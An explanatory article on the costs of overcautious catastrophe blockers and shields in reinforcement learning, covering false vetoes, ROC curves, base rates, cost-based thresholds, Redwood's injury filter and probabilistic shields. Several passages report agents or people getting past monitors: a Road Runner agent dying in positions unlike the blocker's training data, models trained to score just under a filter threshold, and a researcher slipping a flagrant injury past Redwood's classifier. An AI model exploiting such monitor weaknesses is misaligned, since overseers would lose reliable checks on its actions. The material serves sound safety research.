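# The costs of overcautious catastrophe blockers for exploration, performance and competition

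## What a catastrophe blocker does and the two ways it can be wrong

A catastrophe blocker is a person or program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and stops the ones it judges catastrophic. Examples include the safety driver in a self-driving car and a program that screens a robot's commands before they reach the motors. A blocker that must let almost no catastrophes through has to veto actions it only suspects are catastrophic, and some of those would have been harmless and useful. These mistaken vetoes can slow the agent's learning and lower its final performance, which gives its developer a reason to loosen or remove the blocker.

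### Learning by trial, and where the blocker fits

Most research on blockers comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves by acting and observing the results. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

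The agent doesn't know at first which actions bring the most reward, so it has to explore by sometimes trying an action that looks worse than the best one it knows, in case it turns out better. One common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random action with some small probability. If that probability is 10% and there are two actions, the agent takes the worse-looking one on 5% of steps. It keeps doing so however badly that action has turned out before, unless the designer lowers the probability over time.

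Learning by trial and error is fine when the agent can recover from its errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume it can, and essentially rely on trying every possible behaviour. William Saunders, who led an early experiment on blockers, said in an interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), that a car trained this way would have to run people over many times before it learned not to.

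A blocker checks each action the agent proposes against the current state, then either passes it to the environment or vetoes it. After a veto, the environment receives a replacement action, and in many schemes the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts interventions into three kinds. The blocker can substitute an unrelated safe action, such as one from a fail-safe controller. It can substitute the safe action closest to the one proposed, so that a robot's proposed speed of two metres per second might be reduced to 1.2. Or it can restrict the available actions beforehand, so that the agent chooses only among permitted ones.

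The blocker can be wrong in two ways. It can let through a catastrophic action, which is a miss, or block an action that would not have been catastrophic, which is a false veto. Many blockers estimate the probability of catastrophe and stop any action above a set level, the veto threshold. For a given blocker, a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false vetoes, and when catastrophes are rare, it adds many false vetoes for each miss it prevents. Blockers that come with a mathematical proof also accept false vetoes to avoid misses. In the framework of Krasowski and colleagues, the actions a verifier can certify as safe are a subset of the actions that really are safe, so the verifier may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one.

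### Why the blocker leaves poor actions alone

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines a catastrophic action as one the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive is allowed to go too slowly but not to hit a pedestrian.

The blocker allows actions that are merely poor, partly because the agent learns from them and partly because an overseer who vetoed them would need to know how to do the task. Saunders remarked in the interview that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one. *Low stakes alignment*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes the argument more formally. Suppose a system makes T decisions, no single decision can change the total outcome by more than ρ, and retraining lags k decisions behind events. Christiano's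 target is a total loss, relative to a system that served its operators' aims throughout, that grows no faster than ρk√T. With ρ and k both equal to 1 and 10,000 decisions, that is a loss of about 100 points, or a hundredth of a point per decision, and the average keeps falling as the system makes more decisions. If one decision can lose a million points, the limit rises to a hundred million, so retraining can handle small mistakes but something else has to prevent large ones beforehand.

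An early blocking scheme shows how much the size of the gap helps. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) calls it action pruning and illustrates it with a grid of cells in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −200 for entering lava and 0 otherwise. When the agent tries to step into lava, the human sends no action to the environment. The agent stays in the same cell, receives a reward of −200 or lower, and has no indication whether a person or the environment caused this.

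Abel and colleagues then proved that a human with imperfect value estimates can prune actions without ever vetoing the best one. Suppose the human's estimate of every action's long-run value is off by at most β, and the human prunes an action only when its estimate falls more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. The best action always survives, because at worst the human has rated it β too low and a rival β too high. Any other surviving action is at most 4β worse than the best, because estimation error can account for 2β and the slack in the rule for another 2β. In the lava example, an adviser could misjudge values by as much as 45 points and still catch every step into lava without vetoing the best move. To prune moves that merely waste time, the same adviser would need estimates accurate to within a fraction of a point.

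This result assumes that the error stays below β everywhere, including in states nobody has looked at. A classifier trained on examples isn't guaranteed to meet that condition, and the accompanying experiment didn't test one. Abel and colleagues used Catcher, a simplified Pong, and made it catastrophic for the paddle to exceed a speed limit. Over 400,000 actions, the unblocked agent's total return was around five times worse than the blocked agent's, although it had nearly caught up by the end. But the blocker was a short program that checked each action against the speed limit. It made no false vetoes because exceeding that limit was how the experiment defined a catastrophe.

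### The 2017 experiment

Saunders and colleagues, two of whom had worked on action pruning, replaced the exact rule with a learned one. First, a person (Saunders or Sastry) watches a fresh agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours, vetoing every catastrophic action and penalising the agent for proposing it. The researchers record each proposed action and whether the human blocked it, then pause the game and train a neural network on this data to imitate the human's decisions. This network, the blocker, then takes over from the human for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

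Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers stipulated one for each game.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | What happens after a veto | Result under the trained blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action goes ahead without firing | No catastrophes |
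| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent must choose again | Deaths per frame fall from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

They deliberately picked outcomes that a last-moment correction can avert. The overseer therefore needed no skill at the game, and there were probably fewer false vetoes too. When a blocker can wait until the paddle is at the edge of the forbidden zone, there is little uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will follow. A blocker for a heavy car at speed would have to intervene much earlier, while most of the possible outcomes were still harmless.

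The threshold rule matters most for overcaution. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the blocker vetoes any action whose score exceeds the threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted practically no misses and accepted false vetoes to get there. They set the threshold very low at first, which causes many false vetoes, and then raised it gradually until the agent could learn the task. They report that this simple approach sufficed. The procedure is sensible, but it stops once learning becomes possible, and the threshold may need to rise some way further before false vetoes stop doing harm.

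Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, the Pong and Space Invaders agents caused none and still played well. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had never overseen, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe without preventing any of these agents from mastering the game.

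The blocker worked less smoothly in Road Runner. Agents in that game are known to learn that dying at the right moment makes them repeat part of Level 1, where points are easier to earn than on Level 2. An early blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, in a position that looked unlike anything in the blocker's training data. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the network, and the average death rate fell by a factor of 20. Better labels can therefore remove misses, as can a lower threshold.

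The experiment also tested whether penalties alone would prevent catastrophes. A comparison agent received the penalties but was never blocked. It kept causing catastrophes in all three games, even though in Pong and Road Runner the penalty exceeded anything it could earn in a game. In Pong, this happened because of forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid an action stops seeing examples of how bad the action is, its network drifts, and it tries the action again. Even after mastering Pong, the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in a hundred games, and the attempts stopped entirely only when the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices. *Trial without Error* is an old paper for this field, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result. An agent learning to cross slippery ground beside lava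 without a blocker reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

If the agent never becomes safe enough to run without its blocker, the blocker stays in place, and any false vetoes it makes will keep limiting the agent for as long as the system operates.

### What the experiment did not measure

Saunders and colleagues report misses as cumulative counts and as rates per frame, but they give no rate of false vetoes at any threshold. Their evidence on false vetoes consists of reward curves, which show that blocked agents improved faster than agents that were punished but not blocked, and ended with much better scores. From this they conclude that blocking had no visible negative effect on learning.

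That result does rule out false vetoes so numerous that the agent cannot learn. But the comparison agent was easy to beat because it was still causing catastrophes and collecting large penalties for them. A better test would compare the learned blocker with an exact one, which would have been simple to write for Pong, since a few lines of code can check how close the paddle is to the bottom of the screen. Any difference in reward between two otherwise identical agents would then come from the learned blocker's errors.

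A result in the appendix suggests that even correct vetoes change where an agent goes. In Space Invaders, after the human blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed on the far left, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes never went under the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that collecting examples at those barriers would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right instead.

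Later work has used much the same measures of success. In the short conference version of the experiment, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) leave out Road Runner and stress the human labour saved. (They estimate that watching all 5 million frames of Space Invaders would take 125 hours, but their stated pace of 40,000 frames in four hours implies 500.) In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) use several learned blockers together to judge an imagined continuation of the game before the agent takes each action. They claim that the agent needs less experience and causes fewer catastrophes.

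### The price of safety and the price of overcaution

Comparing a blocked agent with the best possible agent overstates the reward lost to false vetoes, because the difference includes reward that no safe agent could have earned.

Christiano's standard avoids this. He describes a learner by its probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward it collects assuming no failure occurs. The usual goal in reinforcement learning is to do as well as the best policy in some class. Christiano weakens this to doing as well as the best policy in that class among those that never make a catastrophic decision. He therefore has to assume that such a policy exists whatever the environment does. This is a strong assumption if outcomes alone define a catastrophe, since a boulder can hit even the most careful driver. It becomes reasonable if a catastrophe has to involve a catastrophically bad decision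 by the agent. Krasowski and colleagues describe a similar concession in engineering, where unavoidable violations caused by others do not count against the system.

That standard lets us split the total shortfall into two parts. For example, suppose a warehouse delivery robot's best route overall is worth 12 but cuts through a loading bay where the robot could crush someone. The best safe route runs alongside the bay behind a barrier and is worth 10. The blocker's camera can't reliably distinguish the two routes, so the blocker vetoes both. The best route it allows goes round the outside of the building and is worth 7.

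- Price of safety: 12 − 10 = 2. No blocker can avoid this, however accurate.
- Price of overcaution: 10 − 7 = 3. A more discerning blocker could recover all of it without any added danger.

Most of the drop from 12 to 7 occurs because the blocker is poor at distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones. Someone who saw only the two numbers would attribute the whole drop to safety, and might conclude that the robot has to take more risks to do better.

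Overcautious blocking sometimes does no harm in practice. A Space Invaders player could in principle shoot a slit through its own barrier and attack from behind it, but the 2017 blocker forbade this. Saunders and colleagues noted that their agent did not appear to use this strategy anyway, and that blocking it did not hurt performance.

Not every false veto lowers the agent's final performance. If the blocker wrongly forbids a detour worth 4 but leaves the route worth 10 open, the best available policy is still as good as before. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent trained behind a blocker eventually reaches the best safe policy. The number of false vetoes is therefore a poor guide to how much they reduce final performance. That depends on whether they block the best safe routes.

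## Why rare catastrophes make false vetoes common

In 2019 the Oxford research group OATML trained a blocker for an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The blocker vetoed any move with an estimated chance of catastrophe above 50%. In practice, the estimates for safe and catastrophic moves overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A threshold low enough to stop the less obvious catastrophes also stops safe moves with similar estimates.

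### The ROC curve

A developer can measure the overlap by running the blocker on actions with known outcomes. At each threshold, the developer computes the share of catastrophic actions that the blocker vetoes (its detection rate) and the share of safe actions that it vetoes (its false-veto rate). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-veto rate on the horizontal axis, with one point per threshold.

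When the threshold is above every score, the blocker vetoes nothing and sits at the bottom left of the plot. Lowering the threshold moves the blocker up and to the right until it reaches the top right, where the threshold is below every score and everything is vetoed. Random vetoes would trace the diagonal, and a perfect blocker would reach the top left corner.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports this tradeoff in simulated control tasks. With a low risk threshold, no training run had a safety violation, but the agent's coverage of the environment was very poor. A high threshold improved coverage, but the safety results were catastrophic.

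The curve also depends on the test cases. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) examines a filter that scores requests to a language model for harmfulness. Raising the filter's threshold hardly changed how many prompts the system answered from one harmful set, because nearly all of them had very high scores. On a second, more challenging set, raising it led the system to answer many more. A developer who tested only the first set would conclude that a looser threshold lets through almost no additional harmful prompts.

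### A better curve

Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, the blocker has to separate dangerous actions from safe ones more accurately, which usually takes better information.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of information for a monitor that flags wrong solutions while a language model is still writing them. One was a separate model trained to grade each step of a mathematical argument. The other was the writing model's confidence in its own words, which requires no extra computation. With both monitors set to flag about 30% of correct solutions, the one using the grading model caught over 90% of the wrong ones and the one using confidence caught about 50%, a gap that no choice of threshold would have closed.

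Sometimes changing the threshold does not prevent false vetoes. *Parallax* (2026) describes a blocker for AI agents that run commands, edit files and send email. At its maximum-security setting, it blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A classifier caused 14 of these false vetoes by scoring ordinary actions, such as writing a file, at 1.00, the maximum. It had learned from examples of hostile instructions hidden in text, which do not resemble an agent's commands. The default setting, which sends the affected types of action to a second evaluator that considers context, blocked none of the 50.

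Catastrophes are also harder to predict further in advance. In CoinRun, a platform game that OATML used, a jump can take about five steps to end in lava, and the agent can't change course in mid-air, so a blocker has to act before the jump. OATML found catastrophes much harder to predict ten steps ahead than one step ahead. Measuring how much five separately trained agents disagreed improved the one-step predictions when the agents had trained on only ten levels, but it helped less with the ten-step predictions.

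A developer can instead change what the agent proposes. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a language model to get past its filter tends to produce outputs that score just under the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. They rewarded outputs for scoring far from the threshold on either side. Judged harmfulness fell in all four models they trained, and helpfulness rose significantly in two. But this reward also favours blatantly harmful outputs, because the filter can easily reject them. That may be acceptable for text that nobody will see, but it is worrying for an agent that operates machinery.

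### Ten catastrophes in a million actions

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 10 are catastrophic. The blocker catches 90% of the catastrophic actions and wrongly vetoes 1% of the rest. It therefore makes 9 correct vetoes and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one veto in a thousand is correct, even though the blocker classifies 99% of all actions correctly.

People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson calculated the effect for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag only one in 100,000 harmless records. He also cited studies of power stations and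 factories that suggest most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. People who review a blocker's vetoes could stop trusting them too.

Rarity doesn't increase the number of false vetoes at a fixed threshold. The blocker in the example would veto about 10,000 safe actions even if none of the million were catastrophic. What rarity changes is how many false vetoes the developer has to accept for each catastrophe prevented, and that number climbs steeply as the threshold falls. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical:

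| Threshold | Catastrophes stopped | False-veto rate | False vetoes | Extra false vetoes per extra catastrophe stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 of 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 140 |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 1% | 10,000 | 4,500 |
| Low | 10 of 10 | 20% | 200,000 | 190,000 |

The problem looks milder in recent measurements on language-model agents. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors were raised on safe runs. But that share depends on how many of the tested runs were unsafe, and it would be higher where unsafe runs are rarer.

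*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, adjusts for this by assuming that 8% of cases are malicious. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of malicious cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. A monitor that just meets both conditions wrongly flags about 2.8% of harmless cases. With the same error rates, a monitor checking a million actions that included 10 catastrophes would raise 7 or 8 correct alarms and about 28,000 false ones.

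### How false vetoes add up over a task

Even a low false-veto rate matters in a long task. If the blocker wrongly vetoes a fraction f of safe actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false veto in T safe actions is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

If the false-veto rate f is 0.1% and the agent takes T = 500 safe actions, the chance of at least one false veto is about 39%. If f is 1%, the chance is over 99%. To keep the chance down to 1%, the blocker could wrongly veto only about one safe action in 50,000.

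Small tests can't confirm a rate that low. A blocker that wrongly vetoes 1% of safe actions has a 60% chance of making no errors in a test of 50 safe actions. The clean result in *Parallax* is therefore weak evidence about a task with hundreds of steps.

A real blocker's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it misjudges one kind of action, it will veto that action whenever it comes up. The average is still half a false veto per 500-step task when f is 0.1%, but some tasks finish without any false vetoes while others fail on every attempt.

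The consequences also depend on what happens after a veto. If the agent can continue with another action, one false veto may do little harm. If a veto ends the task, the blocker in the first example prevents 39% of safe tasks from being finished. Schirmer and colleagues allow for this by counting a false alarm whenever any step of a safe output triggers the monitor, so a 5% limit on false alarms applies to the whole output rather than to each step.

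### The threshold that minimises expected cost

The standard way to choose a threshold is to take the option with the lower expected loss (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). Let p be the probability that an action is catastrophic, C the harm of a catastrophe and B the value lost by vetoing a safe action.

- Allowing the action costs pC on average.
- Vetoing it costs (1 − p)B on average.

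The blocker should therefore veto when pC > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p > B / (B + C).

If a catastrophe is 999 times as bad as a false veto, the blocker should veto any action with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, even one that is 99.8% likely to be safe. Many false vetoes are therefore not estimation errors. A blocker with perfect probabilities would still be right to make up to 999 of them for each correct veto.

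By the same arithmetic, each threshold implies a judgement of how bad a catastrophe is relative to a false veto. OATML's threshold of 50% is optimal only if falling into lava is no worse than losing one safe move. The last 190,000 false vetoes at the lowest threshold in the table above are justified only if a catastrophe is at least 190,000 times as bad as a false veto.

B is small if the replacement action is nearly as good as the vetoed one, and the blocker can then veto freely. B and C can also vary from one action to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank earns 2% of a legitimate card payment that it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and costs $20 if it was legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 4%.

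A classifier's most accurate setting is not necessarily the best one for the whole system. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the filter was best at recognising harmful requests with a threshold of 0.60, but the system's final decisions to answer or refuse were best at 0.74.

### When the harm has no limit

The 2017 Atari experiment defined a catastrophic action as one that is unacceptable under any circumstances. Taken literally, this means that no benefit could outweigh the harm, so C is infinite. As C grows and B stays fixed, the blocking threshold B / (B + C) falls towards zero. A learned classifier almost never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the blocker would stop everything.

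That conclusion assumes that the replacement action is perfectly safe. If it has probability q of causing a catastrophe, the threshold becomes (B + qC) / (B + C), which falls towards q as C grows. The blocker then vetoes every action riskier than the replacement, however useful the action is. For a robot arm that can simply stop, this is almost as restrictive as vetoing everything.

One reply is to give C a finite value. If a catastrophe is ten million times as bad as a false veto, the threshold is about one in ten million. Some actions can then pass, but only if the blocker can distinguish a risk of one in ten million from one in a million. A finite C also means accepting some catastrophes. Over a billion actions, a threshold of one in a million could let through up to about 1,000 catastrophes on average, if every action carried a risk just below it. Someone who deploys many copies of an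 agent would do better to limit the expected number of catastrophes across all of them and derive the threshold from that limit.

Elkan's bank example suggests another reason why the threshold need not fall to zero. The threshold levels off at just under 2% for very large payments, because the bank's earnings from approving a payment grow with its possible loss. Unlimited harm is a problem only when the harm C grows much faster than the benefit B.

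A developer could also narrow the class of forbidden actions. Removing borderline cases reduces the overlap between the scores, and a very precise definition, like the paddle's speed limit in the Catcher experiment, may not need a learned classifier. But narrowing the class makes catastrophes even rarer and provides fewer examples to learn from. It also leaves the agent free to cause any harm outside the definition.

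### Estimating small probabilities from few examples

The threshold rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that one in a thousand of the actions scored at 0.1% is catastrophic. Checking this takes a lot of data, because 10,000 actions with that score would contain only about ten catastrophes.

Developers often add extra catastrophic examples to the training data so that the classifier has enough to learn from, but this inflates its scores. Elkan gives a correction, which assumes that safe actions and catastrophic actions each look the same in training as they do in use. Suppose a blocker is trained on equal numbers of both and then used where 10 actions in a million are catastrophic. A score of 99.9% then corresponds to a real probability of only about 1%. Without the correction, a developer who meant to veto actions with at least a 1% risk would also veto actions with a real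 risk as low as one in ten million.

The correction doesn't fix scores that were already wrong. *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification* (2024) points out that even the best calibration methods leave some error, in an unknown direction, so a classifier may be overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. This matters most when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, because decisions then depend on probabilities near 0 or 1.

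*EVEREST* (2026), a forecasting model for rare events, was tested on 71,625 periods without a solar flare and only 104 with one. Its calibration error was about 0.01 for periods without a flare and 0.42 for those with one. The calibration check used 15 groups, with an average of about seven flares in each.

Schirmer and colleagues choose the threshold directly from labelled examples, so the scores don't need to be calibrated. Their simplest method adds a safety margin of 1/(n + 1) for n examples. To guarantee an average miss rate of 0.1%, a developer would need at least 999 examples of catastrophes, drawn from the same conditions as real use. A stronger guarantee requires a more conservative threshold, so uncertainty itself causes false vetoes.

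Matching conditions are hard to achieve. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of the harmless messages in one large collection of chats. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the messages in another collection prepared with the same filters.

### Redwood's story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested how low a classifier's threshold could go before performance suffered. A language model added one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction, and any continuation that introduced a physical injury counted as a catastrophe. The classifier scored each draft, and if the score exceeded the threshold, the language model wrote another, up to 100 times.

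To choose the threshold, the researchers paid people to compare pairs of unfiltered continuations and pick the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. From these choices they estimated how often readers would prefer filtered text to unfiltered text at any threshold, where 50% means no loss of quality. They chose the lowest threshold that kept the bottom of the 95% confidence interval above 48%. For four versions of the classifier, this gave thresholds between 0.17% and 0.21%. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.18% would be right if an injury were about 550 times as bad as losing one harmless sentence.

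The researchers tested the classifiers on 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries. Each classifier missed two or three injuries and vetoed between 24.5% and 27.8% of the harmless text. That is about ten false vetoes for every correct one, even though injuries were far more common in the test (2.4% of examples) than real catastrophes should be.

Filtering barely changed the text's quality. In a new comparison using 5,000 excerpts, people preferred the filtered text between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

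Vetoing a quarter of harmless text did so little harm because the language model could try again. A story can continue in many equally good ways, so B was little more than the effort of writing another draft. An agent with only one good route to its goal has no such alternative. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability they achieved to the strict thresholds and say that others need to test whether the result holds for open-ended text generation in general. Their raters judged one sentence at a time, so the study can't show whether the filter would make a whole story duller.

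The filter's reliability on ordinary text came mostly from its low threshold. The researchers had also retrained the classifier on examples that people wrote to fool it, which doubled the time contractors needed to find a new mistake with a special editing tool, from 13 minutes to 26. But the ROC curves of the four versions showed no meaningful difference on ordinary text. Even the strict filter missed a flagrant case. After about an hour with the tool, one researcher got a sentence past it in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

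## How much a shield can permit without losing its guarantee

A learned blocker makes false vetoes because its scores cannot fully separate safe actions from dangerous ones. A program computes a shield from a model of the environment, and if the model is correct, the shield comes with a mathematical proof of what it prevents. A shield can still veto actions that would have done no harm. Some of these vetoes come from gaps in the model, but the guarantee requires others, which would remain even if the model were perfect.

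### Working backwards from the bad states

To build a shield, a developer needs a list of bad states and a model of what each action can lead to. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone flying over a grid of cells. The bad states are cells that contain buildings, and wind can push the drone off course. The developer computes the shield for the worst case, as if the wind were an opponent trying to cause a crash.

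1. Mark all the bad states as dangerous.
2. Find every state in which each available action could lead to a dangerous state if the wind does its worst. Mark those states as dangerous too.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new. The unmarked states are the safe set.
4. In each state of the safe set, forbid every action that could take the drone out of the set.

Step 2 makes the shield act early, since a car heading for a cliff too fast to stop is already in a dangerous state.

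*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow would add six litres if nothing flowed out.

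They prove that such a shield guarantees safety and minimum interference, which later papers call maximal permissiveness. It is safe because every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action, and permitted actions lead only to states in the set, so the agent never reaches a bad state. It interferes as little as possible because it forbids an action only if that action could lead to a state from which the worst case is a catastrophe, whatever the agent does next. Any policy that takes such an action carries some risk, so when the tolerated risk is zero, the shield never blocks a safe policy.

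Both proofs hold only relative to the model. Suppose the pipe never delivers more than 1 litre a second. Opening the valve at 95 litres would then be safe, since the level could reach only 98, but the shield would still forbid it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that each veto is necessary in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far. A more precise model would remove such false vetoes. If the pipe can deliver 3 litres a second, more than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds.

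### When every action carries a small risk

The worst-case calculation ignores how likely each outcome is. If a drone's motor could fail at any moment, every state in which the drone is flying is dangerous and the safe set may be empty. Koenighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists in that case, and that the practical remedy is to relax the safety requirement. If a few actions carry no risk and the rest carry a tiny one, the shield forbids all but those few. It is still maximally permissive, because it permits every policy with zero risk, but hardly any such policies exist.

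Koenighofer and colleagues tested shields with different risk tolerances in a simulation where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing a drone. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly all the way round a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than a drone with no shield did.

A tolerance above zero makes sense only with a time limit. If a motor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, the chance of a failure is 0.2% over 20 steps and more than 99.99% over 100,000. With no time limit, every policy would eventually fail, so none could meet a tolerance below 100%. Designers therefore count only catastrophes within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. The drone shields used a horizon of 20 steps.

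### Delta-shields and iterative weakening

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judge each action against the safest one available. For every action, a program computes the chance of a catastrophe within the horizon if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Call this chance r, and let r* be the lowest value of r among the actions in that state. The shield permits the action if

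δ × r ≤ r*,

where the threshold δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, the agent can take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If δ is 1, it can take only the safest, and if δ is 0, it can take any. A higher δ therefore means a stricter shield, the reverse of an ordinary veto threshold. The agent always has at least one permitted action, however bad its situation.

Comparing risks by their ratio has odd results at both extremes. If the safest action has a 40% chance of catastrophe, a δ of 0.5 permits one with an 80% chance. If the safest action has no risk, any δ above zero forbids even a risk of one in a billion. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested shields in four environments where a perfectly safe policy existed, and the delta-shield behaved like the zero-risk shield in all of them. (An MDP, or Markov decision process,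 is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting under uncertainty.) They also prove that a delta-shield can veto actions when no policy could break the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the agent has one choice, between an action with no risk and one with a 5% risk. Both are within the limit, but the delta-shield forbids the second.

The shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* use a fixed risk threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%, instead of the ratio. They permit any action whose risk is below the threshold, and fall back on the least risky action if no action qualifies.

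Jansen and colleagues also propose a way to reduce false vetoes during use, which they call iterative weakening. If the agent stops making progress on its task, the program lowers δ a little, which permits more actions, and restores it once progress resumes. This requires no new calculation, because the risks are already stored in a table. Iterative weakening is reasonable when false vetoes are holding the agent back. But an agent can also be stuck because every remaining route is dangerous, and lack of progress alone doesn't show which is the cause. If the routes are dangerous, weakening the shield would permit actions that should be vetoed.

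### Why checking each action does not limit the total risk

A thought experiment by Koenighofer and colleagues shows what these shields fail to guarantee. An agent takes four steps, and the chance of a catastrophe over all four must not exceed 10%. At each step it can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which we suppose has a 10% risk. Using B once is within the limit.

Suppose the shield permits an action whenever the agent could still keep the risk from that point on within 10%. It then permits B at each of the four steps, because the agent could use A afterwards. An agent that uses B every time has a 34% chance of a catastrophe, although each action passed the check. The fixed thresholds in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* have the same weakness, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can defeat a delta-shield.

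One remedy is to judge each action by assuming the agent will make the worst possible choices afterwards. Jansen and colleagues considered this but warned that it can leave the agent with no permitted action.

A shield can also remember the past and forbid B once the agent has used it. Koenighofer and colleagues object that this penalizes the agent for earlier risks even when they caused no harm, and they prefer to check each action separately. Their objection makes sense for a single run, but a limit on total risk covers all the runs that might have happened. If 100 agents are each allowed to use B twice, with a 10% risk each time, about 19 of them will have a catastrophe. A developer who has promised a total risk of at most 10% must therefore stop agents that survive the first use from using B again.

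### The impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield with a perfect model and a complete memory can't fully solve this problem. In their example, the agent enters one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a fatal action and a safe one, and the limit on total risk is one half.

| Choice in the left room | Choice in the right room | Chance of death | Within the limit? |
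|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Safe | 1/2 | Yes |
| Safe | Fatal | 1/2 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

Suppose the agent proposes the fatal action in the left room. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield vetoes the action, it interferes with an agent that would have been careful in the right room, even though that agent's policy is within the limit. If it permits the action, it has to forbid the fatal action in the right room, since otherwise an agent that takes the fatal action in both rooms would get through. But forbidding it there interferes with an agent that is careful in the left room and reckless in the right, which is also within the limit. So no shield can permit every safe policy and also stop every unsafe one.

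The theorem covers every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 10%, for example, the same conflict arises if the agent has a 20% chance of reaching the rooms. The conflict disappears when the limit is zero. A policy is then safe only if it is safe in both rooms, so the shield can check each room separately.

The argument works just as well for smaller risks, where a veto is easier to call overcautious than when the action is fatal. If each fatal action instead had a 10% chance of catastrophe and the limit were 5%, a shield that guarantees the limit would still have to forbid the risky action in at least one room, and nine out of ten of those vetoes would be false. Better data would not remove these false vetoes, because they don't come from a poor classifier or a vague model.

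The theorem depends on the shield observing only one run at a time. A developer who could analyse the agent's policy in advance would know what it does in both rooms and could approve or reject it as a whole. Shields are useful because they don't require this analysis and work with any policy, including one still changing during training.

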